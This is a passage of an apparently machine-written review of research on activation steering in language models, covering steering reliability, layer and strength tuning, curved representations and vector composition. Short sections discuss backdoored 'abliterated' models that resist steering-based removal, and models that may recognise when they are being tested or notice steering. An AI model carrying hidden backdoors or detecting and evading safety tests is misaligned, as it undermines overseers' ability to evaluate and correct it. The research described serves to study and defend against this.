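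Tan and colleagues tested only multiple-choice answers, because earlier studies had found that these match written answers fairly well. Raj checked that assumption on 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours, using settings he had already fixed. A language model rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4, without being told which answers were steered. The table gives averages over the four models.

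| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only the sycophancy vector worked as intended both when added and when subtracted. Subtracting the refusal vector reduced refusals, but adding it did not increase them. The hallucination score rose whether Raj added or subtracted the vector, which suggests that steering disturbed the answers in a way unrelated to the vector's meaning. Raj did not check the judge against human raters, and 24 prompts is a small sample. Still, the multiple-choice results for refusal and hallucination would have misled a developer who wanted to control written answers.

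### From one model to another

Researchers usually introduce a steering method with results on a few models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, took three published methods and tested them on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. None of the three is CAA, and only one adds a vector to the residual stream:

- **DoLa** compares the model's next-token probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier layer, and favours the tokens whose probability has grown most.
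- **Function vectors** add up the average outputs of the attention heads that matter most when a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. Adding the sum to the residual stream should make the model do the task without examples.
- **Task vectors** serve the same purpose, but they are the whole activation at one layer after a prompt with examples, and they replace the activation of a prompt without examples.

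The DoLa paper tested its method on the first Llama family, where it made answers more factual. Da Silva and colleagues tried it on ten models. With the best settings they could find, TruthfulQA accuracy rose on two models, stayed the same on five and fell on three. It rose from 26% to 32% on the original Llama 7B, but fell from 44% to 39% on Qwen 2 72B. On a second test, in which models pick the factual continuation of a news text, Llama 7B gained five points and Pythia 6.9B lost three. The other eight models moved by at most one point.

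DoLa assumes that a model's factual knowledge builds up gradually across layers, so that a true answer gains more probability in the late layers than a false one. Da Silva and colleagues tracked these probabilities and found that they stayed low for both true and false answers, then rose sharply at the same layer. DoLa's comparison with an earlier layer therefore does little to distinguish true answers from false ones.

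The tests of function and task vectors covered 11 simple tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation. They compared each model's accuracy under steering with its accuracy when the prompt contained five examples. The table shows for how many model-task pairs steering recovered a given share of the five-example accuracy.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | All of it |
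|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Even the best settings left about a quarter of the combinations below half of the five-example accuracy. These figures are also favorable to steering, because Da Silva and colleagues kept the version with the highest accuracy on 50 test words. For function vectors, they searched over eight choices for the number of attention heads, eight strengths and every layer, or as many as 2,048 versions for a 32-layer model.

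None of the model features examined, including the number of layers, type of attention and vocabulary size, clearly explained the differences. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, tended to help function vectors and hurt task vectors. Translating from English was much harder to induce than translating into English.

These results may be compatible with Tan and colleagues' finding that steerability depends mostly on the dataset, because a rank correlation shows only that two models order the behaviours similarly. One model could still respond much more strongly on every behaviour, or need a different layer and strength. Da Silva and colleagues' failure rates do not apply to CAA, since the methods differ, but they are still a reason not to judge any steering method by the one or two models on which its inventors tried it.

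### Strength and layer

A given alpha can mean a gentle push for one behaviour and a violent one for another. The length of the push is alpha times the length of the vector, and vectors for different behaviours have different lengths. The effect also depends on how long the activation is to begin with. Raj expresses this as a relative strength:

relative strength = length of (alpha·v) / typical length of h

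With the multiplier alpha set to 2, a steering vector of length 5 gives a push of length 10, which is 20% of an activation of length 50 but only 5% of one of length 200. A vector of length 15 gives a push of length 30, or 60% of the shorter activation. An experimenter who tunes alpha for the first vector and reuses it for the second triples the push without noticing.

Activation length can change considerably between nearby layers. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) describes steering a 2-billion-parameter model with SAE directions, where the strength of the push scales with the typical activation length. That length was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24, so the same coefficients pushed about 2.5 times as hard at layer 24, and the text became incoherent.

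Models of similar size also need very different values. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) gives recommended ranges from earlier work: 3 to 4 for Mistral-7B, 4 to 6 for Llama 3.1 8B, 13 to 16 for Qwen2.5-7B and 20 to 23 for Falcon-7B. The best value also changed with the steering method.

Matching the relative strength removes only part of the problem, because the best layer varies too. Raj found it at layers 11 to 13 in Llama 2, 12 to 16 in Llama 3.1 and 13 to 15 in Mistral, but 17 to 19 in Qwen2.5, which has fewer layers than the others. Within each model, the best layers for different behaviours were close together. In Llama 2, survival instinct worked best at layer 11, sycophancy at 12 and the other five behaviours at 13. Tan and colleagues likewise found that one layer suited almost all of their datasets, so for CAA on multiple-choice questions the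 best layer depends mostly on the model. For function and task vectors, the best layer also varied widely between tasks.

For written answers, a layer that gives a large effect may be unusable because the text loses coherence. *ORBIT* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports a test of CAA on Llama 3.1 8B with humour and sycophancy at once. The trait score was 0.7 at layers 4 and 28 and peaked at 6.1 at layer 16, where the coherence score fell to 50. In a separate test, doubling the usual steering strength (alpha) gave the highest trait score but cut coherence from 92 to 73.

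*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) reports that the effect had roughly a single peak as the steering strength, alpha, increased. In some settings, the researchers did not use the strength with the largest effect because of its side effects. Experimenters have to find the usable range by testing different strengths.

In practice, researchers tune steering to account for this variation. *AmbiSteer* (2026), which steers models that handle images and text towards asking for clarification, fixes the layers once for all conditions but tunes alpha separately for each model, dataset, type of vector, number of steered layers and form of generation. Each round of tuning needs example questions and a way to score the answers, so steering saves less work compared with fine-tuning. Tuning also optimises an average, so it doesn't protect against anti-steering.

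### A failed attempt to switch off backdoors

*Ghost Hunt*, a small study posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026, shows how this variation can affect a security task. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about the more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, which means someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse. Whoever altered the weights could have added a backdoor at the same time.

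The main steering direction came from a linear probe built with six questions that Anthropic had published for detecting backdoored models. Steering along it worked no better than using random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model. A direction computed from the trigger worked better, but someone who has downloaded a suspicious model would not know the trigger.

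Random directions are a useful baseline because adding any large enough vector can disrupt a behaviour. In Raj's experiments, CAA vectors had an average effect of 12.4 points, while random directions of the same length had an average effect near zero. The failure on backdoors therefore doesn't suggest that steering directions are meaningless in general. It fits better with the poor steering scores of linear probes on AxBench.

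### Do newer models resist steering?

Another small forum study, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* (2026), argues that larger models have a narrower range of steering strengths that are strong enough to have an effect but don't wreck the output. If that range disappears, no strength will work. The study is concerned in particular with safety tests where researchers use steering to stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

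One experiment tested whether steering could make Gemma 3 models of several sizes answer "owl" to the question "What type of bird is a caracara?" (a caracara is a falcon). The steering vector was the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk" in a sentence about the bird, and five simple Python problems were used to check the model's abilities. Steering could make smaller models answer "owl", but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. Two more questions, tried only on the three smaller models, showed the same trend with size, though the answer to a question about planets was easier to change than the others.

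Commenters dispute how much follows from this. One objects that the test used the simplest kind of steering, and that larger models may just need better vectors. Another recommends steering at more layers and using more varied questions. This commenter had tested a different method, which uses gradients and acts on the weights, on Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters and saw no clear limit with size. The post's author accepts that a specific false fact is probably an unusually hard target. The author also suspects that larger models store facts with more redundancy, so a simple push is less likely to override them, and still worries that safety plans would then depend on someone continually finding better steering methods.

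Broader experiments give little support for the idea that steering generally becomes less effective as models get larger. Da Silva and colleagues tested seven models with at least 13 billion parameters, and task vectors worked reasonably well on all of them. In Hsu and colleagues' experiments, fixed-strength steering had its highest average accuracy on the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B. But neither study tested whether steering could make a model state a falsehood that it could easily recognise, and these models are much smaller and older than the leading ones of late 2026.

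The post also suggests that models will learn to notice steering and correct for it. Since late 2025, researchers have tested whether models notice by injecting a concept into a model's activations and asking the model if it detects anything unusual. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated these experiments on a wide range of models and calls the results "fairly messy". Other factors could explain much of the apparent detection, and outsiders cannot run the test on the most capable closed models, which are the most likely to have a real ability to detect steering.

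## Are concepts straight lines inside the model?

A steering vector pushes every activation in the same direction. If a model arranges the values of a concept along a curve, the right direction depends on where the current activation lies, so one vector could help on some inputs and have the wrong effect on others. Researchers have found such curves for weekdays, months and a few other ordered concepts. They have much less evidence that curvature explains why steering is unreliable for honesty, tone or refusal.

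### The weekday circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for concepts that need more than one dimension and can't be split into separate concepts that vary more or less independently, as latitude and longitude do. They grouped similar SAE directions and plotted the activations each group produced. In GPT-2, the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. Weekdays and months did the same in Mistral 7B.

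Engels and colleagues used calendar arithmetic to test whether the model uses the circle seen in the plot. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. The researchers then moved the activation for the starting day to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and found that a point's angle determines which day Mistral uses.

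A small example shows how this affects a steering vector. The seven days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and each following day 51.4 degrees further round. This puts Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43) and Friday at (−0.90, −0.43).

The vector from Monday to Thursday is (−1.90, 0.43). Adding the full vector (alpha = 1) moves Monday exactly to Thursday. Adding half of it (alpha = 0.5) moves Monday to (0.05, 0.22), near the centre of the circle. The closest days to that point, Tuesday and Wednesday, are both 0.80 away, almost as far as neighbouring days are from each other (0.87), so the activation halfway along the straight line doesn't represent any day.

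A vector works even less well on a different day. The vector from Monday to Tuesday, (−0.38, 0.78), should shift any day to the next one. Adding it to Friday gives (−1.28, 0.35), at an angle of 165 degrees. Saturday is at 257 degrees and Thursday at 154, so the vector has moved Friday back by most of a day. This is anti-steering, and it happens even though the vector was estimated without error. Averaging over more days does not help either. The seven one-day steps go around the full circle and add up to zero, so the difference in means for "one day later" is the zero vector.

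Engels and colleagues present the circles they found as a refinement of the linear representation hypothesis. Each circle lies in a plane, and an activation could still be a sum of separate concepts. The results contradict only the claim that every concept is one-dimensional. The researchers were unsure why their search had not found more interpretable examples.

### A ring or seven spokes?

The circle is a problem for linear steering mainly if the points between the days also carry meaning. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that they do. In Mistral, the phrase "very early on Monday" moved the activation a little towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday.

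Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but doubt that they carry information. The shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases about the weather such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. They then steered along the ring in prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along a straight late-minus-early direction, outside the plane of the weekdays, made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

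When the day in a prompt was uncertain ("Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves"), the activation mostly stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre, so uncertainty did not fill the gaps between days either. At an even split, the activation was 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the day was certain. In web text, the words before a weekday shifted the activations for all seven days together and hardly rotated them.

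These findings support much of the linear hypothesis. Each day behaves like its own direction, with the model's confidence as the length, which fits the scaling rule. The context adds a roughly common vector, which fits the addition rule. Part of the counterexample still stands, because the seven directions share one plane and cannot all be at right angles, so pushing towards one day also pushes away from others. Gupta and colleagues caution that weekdays take seven discrete values, and that a continuous concept such as colour may behave differently.

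### Steering along the curve

If the trouble with linear steering is that it leaves the curve, the obvious remedy is to follow it. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, do this in Llama 3.1 8B. For weekdays, the procedure is as follows:

1. Ask the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", record the activation at layer 28 and compress it to 64 numbers.
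2. Average the activations of all questions with the same answer, which gives one point per day.
3. Draw a smooth closed curve through the seven points in calendar order. This curve is an estimate of the activation manifold, the curved region that the model's activations occupy on ordinary text.
4. Choose a start and an end, say Monday and Thursday, and move along the curve between them in 50 steps. At each step, put the point on the curve in place of the model's own activation and record the probabilities of the possible answers.
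5. Do the same along the straight line between the same two points.

Along the curve, the most probable answer moved from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. Near the middle of that line, words other than days sometimes became more probable than any single day, as expected for a point near the centre of the circle.

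To measure this, Wurgaft and colleagues drew a second curve through the unsteered model's answer probabilities. They then added up how far the steered probabilities were from that curve along each path. A lower total means more natural outputs.

| Concept | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 2.42 | 6.95 |
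| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The researchers also ran the test backwards, starting from natural-looking changes in the answer probabilities and searching for activations that would produce them. The paths they found bent much like the fitted curve. For weekdays, the paths matched the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line.

Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that steering is generally brittle, incoherent and prone to side effects because it is flat while the model's representations are curved. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that following the curve improves the intermediate activations. The straight and curved paths start and end at the same points, so a user who wants the model to answer "Thursday" gets the same activation either way. Better intermediate activations help someone who wants a partial effect, but most of the failures on AxBench were failures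 to produce the concept at any usable strength.

The smooth transitions also depend on which layer is steered. Layer 28 is near the end of a 32-layer model, where activations translate fairly directly into probabilities. When Gupta and colleagues steered along the weekday curve at layer 2, the output barely changed near each day, then switched quickly on the way to the next.

Manifold steering needs a lot of prior knowledge, because someone must label the examples by day and specify that the days form a loop. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) instead learns the geometry from the model's answer probabilities. On the same four concepts, this method made the target answer 1.4 to 5.7 times as probable as the better of the two older methods did. Its path was more natural for weekdays and months but less natural for letters and ages. Because the data consist of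 a few hundred facts per task and form clusters, the paper claims only that a curved approximation can be useful, not that a true smooth manifold exists.

### Curveball steering

Weekdays and letters have an obvious order, which honesty and tone lack. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested for curvature in behaviours closer to those people usually steer, including power seeking, corrigibility and rudeness.

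They first measured how curved the activations are by dividing the distance between pairs of activations along a learned surface by the straight-line distance. This ratio should be 1 if the surface is flat, but for four behaviours it was often well above 1. This is weaker evidence of curvature than it looks, because the straight-line distances come from the compressed coordinates of an autoencoder. Unless those coordinates have the same scale as the distances along the surface, a perfectly flat surface can also give a ratio of 10.

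Curveball steering describes each activation in new coordinates, which are products of its original numbers up to the second or third degree, because some curved shapes become flat in these coordinates. For example, the circle x² + y² = 1 becomes the straight line a + b = 1 when a = x² and b = y². The method computes a difference in means in the new coordinates, adds it with strength alpha, and converts the result back to an ordinary activation. It then restores whatever part of the original activation the conversion lost. The shift is constant in the new coordinates, but its size and direction in the original coordinates depend on the starting activation.

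Raval and colleagues first tested this on synthetic data with a known curvature. They placed two groups of points on separate patches of a sphere, embedded the sphere in 512 dimensions, and steered from one group to the other. With a curvature below 2, linear and Curveball steering did about equally well. Above about 8, linear steering broke down because it pushed the points far off the sphere, while Curveball steering stayed stable. But the curvature is 10 divided by the radius, so a more curved sphere is also smaller. Relative to the sphere's size, the same alpha pushes points twice as far at a curvature of 16 as at 8. Part of the breakdown may therefore come from using too large an alpha for a small sphere, which a user could avoid by lowering alpha.

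The tests on real models used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. The first four rows of the table give the largest increase in the probability of the target answer to multiple-choice questions, in percentage points. The last four give the increase in a judge's score, out of 100, for the tone of written answers.

| Behaviour | Phi, linear | Phi, Curveball | Llama, linear | Llama, Curveball |
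|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Power seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Corrigibility | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

Curveball steering beat linear steering in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons. On tone it won three, tied one and lost four, and it made Llama much less rude than linear steering did. The huge gap on corrigibility in Phi needs some caution. Linear steering hardly changed Phi's multiple-choice answers on any behaviour, yet it raised every tone score by at least 61 points, so the strengths tried on the multiple-choice questions may have been too small for linear steering. The scores also measure only how strongly the behaviour appears, not whether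 the text stayed fluent.

Raval and colleagues offer an explanation based more on clusters than on smooth curves. They divided the activations for corrigibility in Llama into clusters and computed a separate steering vector for each. Those vectors pointed well away from the overall vector, which was therefore a compromise between groups of inputs that needed different steering. This would explain anti-steering, and it fits Tan and colleagues' finding that two groups of questions moved in opposite directions. However, corrigibility in Llama is the one multiple-choice test where linear steering did better, and the researchers report similar patterns for other behaviours, so the presence of clusters evidently does not predict which method will do better.

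### One direction for four tasks

Steering could have unintended effects even if a concept lies along a straight line, because later layers can respond to that line in complicated ways. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, built vectors that break the rules of scaling and addition in a language model.

In one experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent to train a single vector that steers for four different tasks, each at a different strength. At one strength, for example, the model writes a response with negative sentiment and does none of the other three tasks. In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer well for their own task. Their sum steers for a third, unrelated task rather than a mixture of the two.

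It takes very little nonlinearity to make this possible. Many neural networks use a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Let s be the distance an activation has moved along some direction, and suppose that a later layer computes

A(s) = ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + ReLU(s − 2).

A is 1 at s = 1 and 0 at s = 2 and s = 3. Shifting A by one gives B(s) = A(s − 1), which is 0 at s = 1 and 1 at s = 2. If A triggers negative sentiment and B triggers something else, doubling the push from s = 1 to s = 2 replaces the negative sentiment with the other behaviour. A model with billions of weights can contain many such combinations, and gradient descent can search for a direction that exploits them.

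One objection is that these vectors are unnatural. Hewitt trained them to behave strangely, and ordinary text might never produce anything like them, so they may reveal little about how a model stores sentiment. Hewitt replies that there is no reason to call a difference in means or an SAE direction more natural, since an average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also an odd object. Vectors trained by gradient descent also steer better. Hewitt accepts that a formal definition of "natural" might avoid the counterexamples, but thinks anyone who believes the distinction matters should supply one.

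The reply is convincing as a warning to people who steer models. A vector tested at one strength may behave differently at another, and two vectors tested separately may behave differently together. Even an ordinary difference-in-means vector can have unexpected effects when its strength changes, as Raj's hallucination vector did.

The experiments are weaker evidence about how models store concepts. The linear hypothesis is that every concept has a direction, and many other directions could correspond to no single concept without contradicting it. Hewitt says the results do not rule out some directions being truly linear, and objects only to treating linearity as a general rule that safety work can rely on. Because the vectors were built to break the rules, the experiments also don't show how often ordinary steering vectors break them.

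### Steering several behaviours at once

Ordinary vectors do cause problems when people add them together. Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, computed CAA vectors for five behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat: myopia, wealth seeking, agreeableness, political sycophancy and opposition to immigration. Each vector except the sycophancy one worked on its own. The researchers then merged all five into a single vector in eight ways, by taking the sum or the average, using tuned or equal strengths, and adding or subtracting the result at layer 15.

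Only myopia still showed substantial effects in the intended direction. The vectors mostly moved opposition to immigration in the wrong direction, and in some cases the model gave nearly the same answer to every question. Averaging five vectors leaves each at a fifth of its strength, so weak effects are expected. But summing them at their tuned strengths also gave erratic results. Adding the sum made the model more myopic than adding the myopia vector alone, and subtracting it also made the model more myopic than it was without steering.

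Injecting the five vectors separately, one at each layer from 11 to 15, worked better. The effects on myopia and wealth seeking were about as large as with a single vector, but those on agreeableness and immigration were smaller and less stable. Hewitt cites this study and one by Hong and colleagues (2026) as evidence that steering for several concepts is hard to make robust, though both studies also offer ways to improve it.

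Part of the difficulty follows from simple geometry. If two vectors of length 1 have a dot product c, then adding a times the first and b times the second moves the activation along the first by

a + bc.

With a = b = 1 and c = −0.4, the first concept gets only 0.6 of the intended push. Adjusting the vectors until they are at right angles removes this overlap. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (2026) reports that after such an adjustment to vectors for personality traits, steering one trait still changed the others, and the steering was sometimes weaker. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) likewise reports that steering one feature often affects many concepts even in idealised settings, and that keeping two features in separate parts of activation space does not guarantee that each will affect only its own concept. The interference must therefore arise partly in the layers that process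 the steered activation.

Adding vectors has worked better in more recent experiments. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports that vectors for the output language, for complying with harmful requests and for conciseness can be added together reliably when each is applied at the right layer and strength. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) kept the directions fixed and trained small gates that adjust the strength of each one to the current activation and the other vectors. This beat constant strengths and four other baselines, including prompting, across a range of languages and behaviours. Since the gates changed only the strengths, the straight directions must have been usable, and the weak point in these cases was the constant alpha.

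### Honesty, tone and refusal

A single steering vector doesn't work on the circle of weekdays because weekdays have many values and no fixed "more" or "less". Refusal has only two values, refuse or comply, and the difference in means points straight from the average activation of one group to that of the other. Curvature between the groups can still cause problems, as can differences in where the groups sit from one context to another, but the shifts don't cancel out as they do for "one day later".

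Several studies have found directions for concepts of this sort. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) cites work that found linear directions for truthfulness, refusal and sentiment. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) describes a study in which Sofroniew and colleagues used differences in means to obtain a direction for each of 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steering along these directions changed which options the model chose. Compared with Curveball steering, plain vectors also had some of their best results on tone, which was among the tasks where Hsu and colleagues found that a fixed vector worked well.

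Successful steering doesn't prove that a vector represents the concept. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke down steering vectors for 950 concepts into SAE directions. If a vector for the Golden Gate Bridge represents the bridge, the SAE direction with that label should be among its main components. Across four steering methods and five layers of the 2B Gemma model, the matching direction appeared in the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. The vectors may work through something other than the concept's own direction. It is equally possible that the SAE labels are inaccurate, which Wu and colleagues partly blamed for the poor SAE results on AxBench.

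The earlier AxBench comparisons are evidence against geometry as the main reason steering is weaker than fine-tuning. The constant vectors that Gröger and colleagues trained scored almost as well as LoRA, and so did ReFT-r1 at a well-chosen layer. No constant vector could have done this if the shape of the activation manifold prevented steering in a straight line from working. But those scores are averages over many inputs, so curvature or clustering could still explain why a vector's effect varies so much between inputs.

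Nobody has yet run the decisive experiment for honesty or refusal. Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal, sycophancy and persuasion as concepts still to test. They also measured only the next token, while sycophancy appears over a whole answer. Raval and colleagues come closest. They tested power seeking and corrigibility in models of no more than 4 billion parameters, with mixed results.

The papers on curved steering by Wurgaft, Oozeer, Raval and their colleagues compare their methods only with other kinds of steering, so they don't show how much of the gap between steering and fine-tuning a better geometry would close. Van der Weij and colleagues did compare steering with a method that changes the model itself. They used steering to reduce Llama 2's coding ability while preserving its performance on ordinary text, and judged an earlier technique that prunes parts of the network to be substantially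 more effective.

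## Does the usual recipe find a stable direction?

Gradient descent often finds a good constant steering vector where the usual recipe, taking the difference in means, does not, so the recipe must miss directions that exist. The cause could be too few examples, or examples that mix something else into the average along with the behaviour. Experiments mostly rule out the number of examples as the cause, and their content matters more.

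### How many examples a vector needs

Braun measured how quickly CAA vectors settle down, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 multiple-choice datasets of the kind Tan and colleagues had used. The reference vector for each dataset came from 500 pairs of activations. Braun then drew 25 random subsets at each of several smaller sizes and compared their vectors with the reference. The measure was cosine similarity, which compares directions and ignores length:

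cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For most datasets, it passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150.

A short calculation gives a feel for these numbers. Suppose the difference from a single pair is typically M times as long as the average of a very large number of pairs. The average of n pairs then has a cosine of about

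1 / √(1 + (M² − 1)/n)

with the large-sample average. In Braun's data, M was near 2 for the behaviours that were easiest to steer and above 4 for the hardest.

| Number of pairs | Cosine if M = 2 | Cosine if M = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 150 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 250 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

So a shortage of examples may have hurt some small experiments, such as the backdoor study, whose main probe came from six questions. But Braun's vectors used 250 pairs each and still moved about a third of the test questions the wrong way, so a shortage of examples cannot explain those failures.

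### When the examples disagree

More data makes the average more precise, but it doesn't make the individual differences resemble it. Braun measures that resemblance as directional agreement, the mean cosine similarity between the steering vector and each difference averaged to produce it. In the earlier two-number example, the differences (3, 1) and (1, 1) have cosines of 0.99 and 0.95 with their average, so the directional agreement is 0.97.

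Now suppose the differences are (2, 3) and (2, −3), where the first number reflects the behaviour and the second reflects whether the target answer was A or B. The agreement is only 0.55, but the average is (2, 0), which points exactly along the behaviour because the effects of the answer letters cancel out. Low agreement therefore doesn't prove that a vector is bad. It is still a warning sign, because when the behaviour makes up only a small part of each difference, other patterns in the data can more easily remain after averaging and dominate the result.

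A related measure, separability, looks at the two groups of activations instead of the pairs. Braun projects every activation onto the line through the two group averages and computes the discriminability index

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √((variance₊ + variance₋)/2)

from the projected values. The original example had activations (3, 2) and (1, 0) with the behaviour and (0, 1) and (0, −1) without it, which gives a d′ of 2.2. When two groups overlap almost completely, d′ is close to zero.

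Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement and higher separability both had statistically significant correlations with larger average effects and fewer anti-steered questions. For the six behaviours hardest to steer, many individual activation differences were nearly perpendicular to the steering vector.

In their tests of six newer models, Bhattarai and Alhanai replaced d′ with a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups. The table gives each measure's correlation with steerability across all combinations of dataset and layer.

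| Model | Directional agreement | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 | 0.75 |

With all models pooled, the correlation between the signal-to-noise ratio and steerability was 0.76, so the ratio accounted for 58% of the variance in steerability. The correlation was 0.74 after controlling for differences between datasets, and the same after controlling for differences between layers. More elaborate descriptions of the shape of the activations predicted steerability less well. A developer can compute the simple measures before steering anything, which takes little compute, and use them to test whether a vector is worth trying.

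Part of the correlation is automatic, however, because differences that disagree partly cancel when averaged. This shortens the steering vector, so the same alpha changes the activations less. In Braun's data the individual differences had similar lengths across datasets, so a vector with M = 4 would be only about half as long as one with M = 2. A shorter vector explains a smaller effect, but not why low agreement also goes with more anti-steering, because shortening a vector doesn't reverse its direction.

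Bhattarai and Alhanai tested what the measures detect by building artificial activations from a known "true" direction plus a random mixture of other directions. The closer the difference in means came to the true direction, the higher the signal-to-noise ratio, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The number of other directions mixed in mattered much less (−0.33), and the overlap between directions did not matter. If a behaviour has a true direction, a low ratio suggests that the recipe has not recovered it well.

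But the contamination in this simulation is random noise, which more examples would average away. Vectors computed from 250 real pairs have almost converged, yet many of them still steer badly. Either the real data contain patterns that don't average away, or some behaviours have no single direction to recover. Correlations can't show which explanation is right, and both studies say they did not establish a cause.

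Braun also checked whether another direction would separate the groups better. On the hardest datasets, where the two groups overlapped along the steering vector, trained linear classifiers separated them with little or no overlap. This is limited evidence that a better steering direction exists, because the classifiers had 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each, and with so many dimensions a flat boundary can separate almost any division of the examples, even a random one. AxBench had also shown that a direction can detect a concept well but steer poorly.

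### Seven prompts, seven vectors

If the examples are to blame, better ones should help. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun and four co-authors varied the training prompts by combining three features: the answer letter at the end, an instruction at the start to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. There are seven usable combinations, because leaving out all three features would make the positive and negative prompts identical. The test questions always had the same plain format.

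The seven recipes produced different vectors for the same behaviour, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. But their average effects were similar, and none was clearly the best. Behaviours that were easy to steer with one type of prompt were mostly easy to steer with the others.

Vectors can also change when the prompt changes how the unsteered model answers. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), the preprint of the study by Tan and colleagues, compared vectors from different versions of each dataset. The vectors were less similar when the unsteered model's answers differed more between versions, with a correlation of −0.63 in Llama and −0.86 in Qwen.

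Braun concludes that unreliability depends mainly on how the model represents a behaviour, and that better training data are unlikely to fix it. The results for prompts with instructions fit this view, but they also weaken the case that low directional agreement causes the unreliability. Vectors from these prompts steered no better, even though the individual differences agreed much more closely. When the prompt had no answer letter, ten pairs were enough to bring most vectors above a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the full-data vector.

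Agreement might rise without any benefit because every positive prompt begins with the same instruction and every negative prompt with the opposite one. All the differences therefore share whatever the instructions add, which raises agreement but need not bring the differences closer to the behaviour. So agreement can show which behaviours will be hard to steer under one recipe, but the recipe with the highest agreement may not produce a better vector.

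The choice of prompt used to make the vector hardly changed how well steering worked overall, but it did change which inputs backfired. Vectors from different prompts often helped different questions. For some pairs of prompt types the effects were negatively correlated, so questions that gained most from one vector tended to gain least from the other. A developer who replaced one vector with another of equal average quality would have to find the failures again.

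### Can different vectors be equivalent?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason why different vectors could do the same job. Let J be the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in each output logit for a small change in each number of the activation. For a small push,

logits(h + alpha·v) ≈ logits(h) + alpha·Jv.

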